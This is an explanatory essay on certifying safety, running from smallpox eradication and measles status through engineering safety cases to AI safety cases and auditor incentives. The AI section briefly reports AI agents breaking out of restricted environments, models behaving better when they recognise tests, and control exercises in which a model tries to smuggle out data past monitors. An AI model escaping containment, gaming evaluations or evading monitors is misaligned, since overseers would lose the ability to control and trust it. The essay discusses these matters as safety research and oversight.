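A lack of reported smallpox cases was poor evidence that the disease was absent, because officials had reasons not to report cases. In Indonesia, some concealed them for fear of punishment. In parts of India, the authorities took a reported case as a sign that the local health officer had vaccinated carelessly, and might transfer him. In 1971, neither the Indian government nor WHO knew of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist recognised smallpox in a television news film.

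Rewards changed these incentives. A government that paid for reports showed its officials that it wanted to hear about cases. If a senior officer still suppressed a report, his junior staff could bypass him and claim the money. In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case caught from another person. Reports arrived from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the reward.

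Meanwhile, search teams in the last countries to have smallpox visited every house several times, completing each round within three or four weeks. Other staff then revisited a random sample of these places to assess the searchers' work. They asked people whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was. Because the amount had changed over time, staff could tell from the answers how recently people had been told.

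Smallpox scars provided another check. About 70 per cent of survivors of the severe Asian form had permanent pockmarks on the face. Survey teams examined children up to the age of 15 and asked when each scarred child had been ill. The most recent illness showed when smallpox had last circulated. The older children served as a control. Some had caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scars at all had probably not looked properly. Software testers similarly plant faults to check whether their tests can find them.

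If a hidden outbreak had left ten survivors among the children a team examined, the chance that none had pockmarks would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A milder form of smallpox scarred only about 7 per cent of its victims, so the chance would be 0.93^10, or 48 per cent. Countries that had seen only the mild form therefore monitored chickenpox, which doctors sometimes confused with it. Health workers who were finding most chickenpox cases would probably have found smallpox too. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow found no smallpox virus in 8,930 specimens that WHO received in 1978 and 1979.

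### Who judged the evidence

WHO's staff recognised that outsiders might doubt their objectivity because they had a stake in the smallpox campaign's success, so they asked commissions of international experts to judge each country's evidence. The first commission, for South America in 1973, did this poorly. Brazil had been the last infected country on the continent, and its government insisted that its own secretary of public health be chairman. Several members had worked on the campaign. The commission examined the records superficially, though its conclusion that smallpox had gone proved correct. It also recommended that routine vaccination continue, although ending it was a main purpose of eradication.

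The following year, WHO asked nearby Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission for Indonesia, because they had the most to lose from a false certificate. Both nominees arrived sceptical. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. An Indonesian health official who also sat on the commission told the members they could go anywhere, with anyone, and ask whatever they liked, and they left satisfied. Later commissions included few officials from the countries under review.

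Seventy-six experts from 48 countries served on these commissions, which certified 63 countries. A Global Commission assessed another 16 using expert visits or detailed reports, and accepted signed declarations from the rest. On 26 October 1979, exactly two years after the last person naturally infected with smallpox fell ill in Somalia, WHO held a ceremony in Nairobi to certify Africa. The Global Commission approved its final report in December, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated the following May.

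The commissions were only partly independent. WHO chose their members and decided when each country was ready for a visit, and its smallpox unit drafted the Global Commission's final report. WHO asked each country's commission either to declare itself satisfied or to say what further measures would satisfy it, with no option to declare failure. But the commissioners picked the villages they visited, and a single confirmed case anywhere, whoever found it, could have refuted the claim of eradication. That probably did more to keep WHO honest than the choice of commissioners. No natural case has appeared since 1977. In 1984, however, WHO learned of outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, although smallpox had supposedly ended there in about 1960, so the Global Commission had certified China on an incomplete history.

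### The Birmingham outbreak

In August 1978, ten months after the last case in Somalia, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England. It came from a university laboratory that was experimenting with the virus, and it killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, had served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan free of smallpox.

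Restarting the two-year clock would have delayed certification until the autumn of 1980, and the Global Commission decided against it. The 1971 criterion excluded "well-defined and contained importations", and the commission treated the outbreak as if a traveller had brought it from an infected country. That was reasonable, because a leak from a known laboratory is not evidence of a hidden chain of infection elsewhere. But the criterion didn't mention laboratories, so the commission had to stretch the exception.

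The outbreak also showed that laboratory stocks of the virus were a danger the certificate did not cover. Weeks earlier, WHO had counted at least 14 laboratories that still held the virus, out of at least 76 it had identified. Eradication solved the risk of natural smallpox, but the risk from the remaining stocks still has to be managed.

### Polio

Most people who catch polio never know it, so the virus is much harder to find. Of the three wild types, type 1 paralyses about one infected person in 200 and type 2 about one in 2,000. By the rule of three, type 1 would have to infect about 600 people, and type 2 about 6,000, before there was a 95 per cent chance of at least one case of paralysis.

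Health workers therefore test sewage as well as patients. They also investigate every child who develops sudden limp paralysis, which provides a control much like the one from chickenpox. Surveillance traditionally counts as good enough only if it finds at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. The long-standing criterion for certifying a region has been three years without wild virus under surveillance of that quality.

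A global commission certified wild poliovirus type 2 as eradicated in 2015, 16 years after it was last detected, and type 3 in 2019, seven years after its last detection. Type 1 persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together recorded 12 cases in 2023 and 99 in 2024.

The certification that wild type 2 poliovirus had been eradicated has held up, but the decision that followed required a broader claim. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses that vaccinated children can pass to others. Where too few people are immune, a weakened virus can spread long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. By 2016 the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing outbreaks in this way while protecting against a wild virus that no longer existed. That April, countries still using oral vaccine with type 2 switched to a version without it.

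Planners had expected the leftover type 2 vaccine virus to die out. Instead it spread among children born after the switch, who had little protection against it. Emergency campaigns used live type 2 vaccine to stop these outbreaks and sometimes started new ones. The outbreaks have paralysed more than 3,000 children, and evaluators working for the eradication programme later judged the switch a failure. The commission had certified that *wild* type 2 virus was gone, but withdrawing the vaccine was safe only if no type 2 virus that could still spread remained, including virus from the vaccine itself.

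### Measles, a status countries can lose

Health authorities certify measles elimination by country and region, and they can withdraw the certification. A country has eliminated measles when it can show at least 12 months without endemic spread, according to CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns*. Travellers may still bring the virus in and start short outbreaks. The country loses its status if the same lineage of the virus circulates continuously for 12 months or more.

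Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025. An outbreak that began in New Brunswick in October 2024 had grown to more than 5,000 cases, and an expert commission concluded that the virus had circulated for at least a year. As a result, the Americas also lost their status as a region, according to WHO's regional office, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025). Venezuela had lost its status in 2018 and Brazil in 2019, and the region had regained its own only in 2024.

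PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the US measles outbreak from 20 January 2025 and the Mexican one from 1 February. The commission first invited both countries to a review in April 2026. In March, PAHO moved the reviews to the commission's regular November meeting to simplify its schedule, according to PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026). On 17 November, PAHO withdrew measles elimination status from both countries and Bolivia after the commission found that one lineage had circulated in each for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

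The United States therefore kept its measles elimination status for almost ten months after the outbreak passed one year. The process was even slower in Europe. Down To Earth's *US loses measles elimination status as global cases rise* (2026) reports WHO's January 2026 announcement that six countries, including Britain and Spain, had lost their status based on 2024 data.

Much of the American evidence came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An independent American panel assessed the CDC's report and presented the report and its assessment to PAHO. The report is confidential, but according to *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026), a person familiar with it said the CDC had found 12 months of continuous transmission. If so, the agency supplied evidence against its own country's measles-free status. Such evidence is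 easier to believe than a claim of success, and a rule based on the virus's lineage and a fixed number of months leaves less room for dispute.

A country that loses its measles elimination status faces no formal penalty, WHO told CNN (*Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status*). When the US lost the status, the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans (CNA, *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*). She is right, but losing the designation can show that this protection is failing.

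It is a late warning, though. One person with measles can infect up to 18 others if none of them are immune. At that rate, an outbreak shrinks only if fewer than one in 18 contacts are susceptible, which means more than 94 per cent of people have to be immune. The share of American kindergarten children with the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). The unvaccinated share rose by more than half, from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent. By 12 November the United States had 5,412 confirmed cases for 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

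A country's measles elimination status depends on how long the virus keeps spreading there rather than on how many people it harms. A country with large outbreaks from separate importations can remain certified if each outbreak ends within a year. Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026) reports that measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, the fewest ever, while the number of countries with verified elimination fell from 95 at the end of that year to 92.

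A country can regain its measles elimination status by submitting a corrective plan and then showing 12 months without endemic spread. Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026 and still has to complete the 12 months. Even a country that has never lost its status has to keep vaccinating, so the status means that the risk is being managed.

### Recombinant DNA

Experts can also declare success because a danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The next year the US National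 Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned some experiments and restricted others to secure laboratories or specially weakened bacteria.

Researchers then tested the hazard. When volunteers swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments, it survived poorly in their intestines. In a more direct test, a group at NIH inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma suited the test because a very small dose infects a mouse. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the animals. Critics pointed out that some preparations with linked copies of the DNA caused infections when the researchers injected them, though far less readily than the virus itself.

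NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. Biologists have since used the technique on an enormous scale without causing a known epidemic. But the early tests supported only the claim that one feeble strain of bacteria was unlikely to spread a dangerous gene. They provided little evidence about hardier bacteria or untested genes.

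The other complaint was that scientists had judged the safety of their own work. People who wanted to do the experiments had defined the hazard, designed many of the tests and advised on the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of local residents to review it. The residents allowed the work to proceed with extra safeguards. They had to learn the science largely from scientists, but their careers did not depend on the answer, so their agreement is better evidence than the researchers' agreement. The government also added more outsiders to NIH's advisory committee in 1978.

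The table compares the terms of the four declarations.

| Declaration | Claim | Waiting period set in advance | Who judged | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1980 | No natural spread anywhere | 2 years | Outside experts chosen by WHO | A natural case |
| Wild polio type 2, 2015 | No wild type 2 virus in circulation | 3 years | A global commission | Renewed spread of the wild virus |
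| Measles, by country | No endemic spread | 12 months | A regional commission | The same lineage spreading for 12 months |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1979 | Most experiments need few precautions | None | NIH, advised mainly by scientists | Nothing specified |

The three disease programmes made limited claims, set a waiting period in advance, had outsiders check the evidence and knew what would prove them wrong. NIH could have tightened its rules again, but it had no equivalent test for when to do so. A fixed waiting period would also have helped NIH less. Two years without a smallpox case was strong evidence that the disease was gone, because any hidden chain of transmission had to produce a new case every few weeks, whereas cancer in laboratory workers can take decades to appear.

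## Safety cases as a way to combine evidence

Tests, trials, calculations, operating records and waiting periods each leave gaps, so none can show on its own that a system is safe. Engineers in several industries therefore combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, and evidence as the test results, data and other facts that support it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a context, which describes who will use the system, where and how, because the same system can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

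### A safety case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug such as morphine into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps from 2005 to 2009, and in 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case with each new pump. The table outlines a safety case for a hypothetical pump.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump gives a dangerous overdose no more than once in a million hours of use |
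| Context | Trained nurses use it on adult wards and choose each drug from a list stored in the pump, which has a maximum rate for every drug |
| Argument | An overdose can happen only if the motor runs too fast, a nurse enters too high a rate, or the drug drains into the patient when a nurse takes the tube out of the pump. Added together, these are rare enough |
| Evidence | Failure records for the motor, and tests of the monitor that stops it, the stored list and the clamp that closes the tube |

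Suppose the motor runs too fast once in 100,000 hours and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 1,000. That gives 0.01 overdoses per million hours. Nurses enter a new rate every ten hours on average, and one entry in 1,000 is ten times too high, but the pump refuses every such entry for a drug on the list. The clamp fails dangerously 0.2 times per million hours. The total is 0.21 per million hours, about a fifth of the limit.

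Reviewers can now question a particular part of the case. An engineer notices that the motor and its monitor depend on the same clock chip, so a fault in the chip could make the motor race and disable the monitor. If one motor failure in 50 happens this way, the pump gives another 0.2 overdoses per million hours. She is questioning the argument, because the manufacturer multiplied two failure rates as though they were independent. With the total at 0.41, the pump still passes.

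A ward nurse doubts the context because, he says, nurses skip the list and type in a rate directly when the ward is busy. If they do that for one entry in ten, the pump will give about ten overdoses per million hours. That is ten times the limit, even though every test result in the case is correct.

The manufacturer can settle the nurse's doubt with the pumps' logs. To keep the total below one, nurses must skip the list for fewer than about 0.6 per cent of entries. By the rule of three, about 500 entries from typical wards, with none outside the list, would show this at 95 per cent confidence. No log can show whether there is a fourth way to overdose a patient, but the assumption that there isn't one is now written down, so a reviewer can challenge it.

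### From reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases belong to an approach in which the regulator sets a goal and each operator must show how it will meet it, rather than one in which the regulator writes detailed rules and checks that everyone follows them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The approach suited that industry because a new reactor design may have dangers that no existing rule covers, and the operator usually understands the reactor better than an inspector does.

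Safety cases spread after the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. Workers on the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every platform submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. British railways followed in 1994. Feakins and colleagues list hospitals, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learning software among the later users.

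They also stress that engineers should start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of use. If engineers write the case only to get a finished product approved, it can become what specialists call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

### The Nimrod

The worst known example of paper safety concerned the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. The Ministry of Defence wanted safety cases for its older aircraft as well as its new ones. The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005 by its manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's project team. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air.

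The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said drawing it up had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting its safety. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards on its list open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell the ministry how many. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports.

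The 30-year record was also weaker than it looked, because the aircraft had flown in its final, dangerous form for only about half of that time. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to the original layout of the hot pipe, an extra hot-air system added in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment added in about 1989.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename it the "risk case". The document would set out what could go wrong instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe, and it would be short enough for people to read. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

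### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blames the method as well as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which is a form of confirmation bias. She wants analysts to try instead to show that the system is unsafe, early enough for engineers to change the design.

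For example, a team asked to prove the infusion pump safe would test its stored list of drugs thoroughly and record that the pump refused every tenfold dosing error. A team looking for ways the pump could give an overdose might instead spend a night on a busy ward and see nurses skip the list.

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can write the objections into the case itself. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby turned this idea into a method called Assurance 2.0, which they first set out in 2020. Its most basic rule is that each larger claim must follow from the smaller claims below it, and the author must state any assumption this requires as a further claim. "Nurses use the list" and "there is no fourth way to cause an overdose" would then both need evidence of their own.

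Bloomfield and Rushby also want safety case writers to ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the manufacturer supports the claim that nurses use the list with certificates from their training course. Nurses who skip the list have the same certificates, so the certificates are about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and they add almost no support for it. A log in which 50 entries in a row came from the list is much better evidence, since nurses who skip it one time in ten would produce such a log only about once in 200 times.

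Finally, the author records every serious doubt, called a defeater, beside the part of the argument it threatens. The author then answers each defeater with evidence, changes the design or the claim, or leaves it as a residual doubt for the system's approver to accept openly. The case is finished when nobody can think of a credible doubt that would change the decision.

This partly answers Leveson's objection, because a reviewer can see which doubts the authors considered and how they dealt with them. But people can record a danger and still underestimate it. BAE's list of hazards already included fire in the part of the Nimrod where this one probably began, but its staff had rated the risk too low. There is also no clear point at which a list of doubts is complete, and authors who want approval can fill it with easy ones. Assurance 2.0 therefore needs someone with no stake in approval to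 choose some of the doubts and judge the answers.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Few people have tested whether safety cases improve safety, and nobody has run a randomised trial of them on oil platforms. The offshore record is encouraging but weak evidence. Between 1965 and 1992, one platform accident in British waters, Piper Alpha, killed more than 100 people, and apparently none has since. If the underlying rate were still one in 27 years, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of no such accident in the 34 years to 2026. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that safety cases had caused it, because after Piper Alpha the government also transferred offshore safety to a different regulator and made operators fit emergency valves to their pipelines.

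The US Navy achieved a much clearer improvement by other means. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The last was the *Thresher*, with 129 people on board. The Navy then began a programme called SUBSAFE, in which inspectors demand documentary proof that every part that keeps water out meets its specification. It has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Chance can't explain that, although better technology may explain some of it. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* presents SUBSAFE as a model. The programme's record is good evidence that a strict programme can work without safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases fail. SUBSAFE also suits a hazard that engineers already understand well, in this case flooding.

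Researchers have found it easier to study the arguments in safety cases than to study accidents. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for reasoning errors in real safety cases and found enough to draw up a classification. Readers can easily miss such errors in a long case, so some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested twelve of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Most of the methods' inventors had given one worked example with a reasonable-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, for instance by changing the evidence, and found that all twelve methods could produce implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on such a method to approve a critical system until researchers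 have validated it.

Suppose, for example, that the pump's case has four pieces of evidence, each deserving 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying these figures gives 81 per cent. If the manufacturer splits each test report into two, and the reviewer gives all eight the same 95 per cent, the result falls to 66 per cent although nothing about the pump has changed. Averaging avoids that problem but creates a worse one. If one of the eight reports is worthless, the average is still 83 per cent, even if that report was the only evidence that the motor will stop.

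A safety case without such a number can still help a reader find the weakest step in the argument. But deciding whether the whole argument is strong enough remains a matter of judgement.

### AI developers adopt the method

Researchers began to apply safety cases to frontier AI models in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued for the method more generally, saying that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

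The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year. Its researchers have written templates, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. Another, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, considers an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out secret data. The evidence would come from an exercise in which testers build a version of the model that tries to do so, and the company counts how often its monitoring catches the attempt. As with the pump, how useful the result is depends on further assumptions. The testers' version must be at least as good at stealing data as the real model could be, and the monitoring must work as well in real use as it did in the exercise.

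Lee and colleagues explain why the older method fits AI models badly. The engineers of an aircraft control system write down in advance what each part should do and how it could fail, and the safety case stays valid until the design changes. Developers train an AI model on a huge amount of data and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour may also vary with the wording of a request. If a hospital or bank builds a service on another company's model, that company can update the model without notice, and the safety case would then describe the old system.

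Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, mainly criticise how AI researchers use safety cases. Most of the AI cases they reviewed argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. A comparable AI case would cover, for example, how the developer handled the training data to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons, and whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can follow.

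They add that early papers on AI safety cases recommended the method because nuclear power and aviation use it. That reason doesn't hold if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on. Some AI safety work has also misapplied details of the method. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, and the *International AI Safety Report* repeated the suggestion, but Haddon-Cave had proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases. The institute's cyberattack outline bases one claim on test results without an argument connecting the two.

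The comparison with aircraft is more convincing for hardware than for software, where the link between careful work and reliability is unproven. Evidence about how a company trained a model has the same weakness, but it would fail for different reasons from a test at release. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, which would make a good result weak evidence of safety. A record of which behaviour the company rewarded during training doesn't depend on how the model behaves during the test.

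Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he wrote that if extremely capable AI arrived within about four years, companies would probably be unable to show convincingly that the risk was very low, and would continue anyway because their competitors would. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks that the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his criticism of the method but not his forecast of what companies will do under pressure.

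### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI wrote *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, after several of its AI agents had broken out of restricted environments. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

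The documents have to cover three kinds of protection, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports:

- **Alignment.** The team checks the training tasks and the automatic graders, so that the model isn't rewarded for cheating, and tracks whether it recognises when it is being tested.
- **Containment.** The team secures the closed environment in which the model runs, keeps attacking that environment to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what the model did.
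- **Monitoring.** Automatic monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a fixed time, the training run pauses automatically.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to begin pausing all affected runs immediately. Each run's leader also answers for its safety case in their performance review.

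The written dissent directly counters confirmation bias, and the checks on training tasks address part of the York criticism because they concern how OpenAI builds a model. The vetoes can only make the process stricter. If the head of research is too eager to continue a run to judge it fairly, the head of safety can still stop it. But all these people, including the dissenter, work for the company that wants the model.

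The guidelines also leave gaps. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds that block a run if a model recognises tests too often, but the reported rules don't state how low the overall risk has to be, so senior leaders decide case by case how much risk is acceptable.

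In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the full list a good one to aspire to, but he did not think that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to hold a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff. He also worried about enumerating the remaining risks. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, and the same is true of the pump's three routes to an overdose.

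### What has followed

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and resumed it on 1 October, three days after it issued the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. These tests and fixes are useful evidence for the containment part of a safety case. Three days is a short time to write, challenge and approve a whole safety case, although OpenAI may have begun the work earlier.

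At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Jasmine Wang had helped to lead its safety-case programme, according to their open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had outlined the case against data theft. The three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, which matters for a process that relies on employees to write candid dissents. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

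In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. This goes beyond the September guidelines, which covered only training. OpenAI said that during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once the model has wider access to the world, the company has to rely more on alignment. This outlines an argument, but by early December OpenAI had apparently not published a completed safety case for any training run, so outsiders could judge the procedure but not an argument produced by following it.

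Some outsiders will see more. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Transluce, will receive safety-case documents, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might work against the company: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because if the monitors would miss most attempts, the absence of known attempts is little evidence that none occurred.

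On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Industry-wide limits would supply a rule that a company can't adjust to suit its own results, which the September guidelines lacked. But OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in a model's reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company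 can check them.

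## Who certifies, and who pays them

OpenAI chose the assessors who will check its safety work, just as companies in most industries choose their auditors. The company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The effect of this is hard to measure, because people hire auditors when they don't know the truth themselves. Economists measured it in Gujarat, India, by having a second team test pollution at factories that auditors had already checked.

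### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the wastewater and the chimney gases. Under the original system, each plant hired its own auditor for an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

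*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the board on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and assigned each one an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

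Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of their readings were in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent.

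Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

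Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers expect the changes to work better in combination, because higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and with rechecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

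This approach is harder to apply to rare harms, because nobody can re-measure a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster the way an engineer can re-measure a chimney two weeks later. Suppose a strict assessor passes only systems with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year, and a lax one passes systems with a one-in-1,000 chance. If each certifies 20 systems that run for ten years, the strict assessor has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no disasters and the lax one has an 82 per cent chance, so a bonus based on disasters avoided would usually reward both.

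A second team can still check the assessor's work by repeating a random sample of the tests, comparing the report with the original logs and planting faults for the assessor to find. These checks would expose invented results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not a hazard that both teams had overlooked.

### Estimates of shuttle risk

People inside one organisation can also disagree widely about a risk. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official inquiry's report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* records estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about one in 100 and managers at about one in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

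The estimates for the shuttle's main engines differed by just as much.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers' estimate of the risk of engine failure was more than 300 times higher than that of the managers they reported to. The independent adviser gave the highest estimate, which fits the usual worry about people who assess their own work. But NASA's managers were more optimistic than the company that built the engines.

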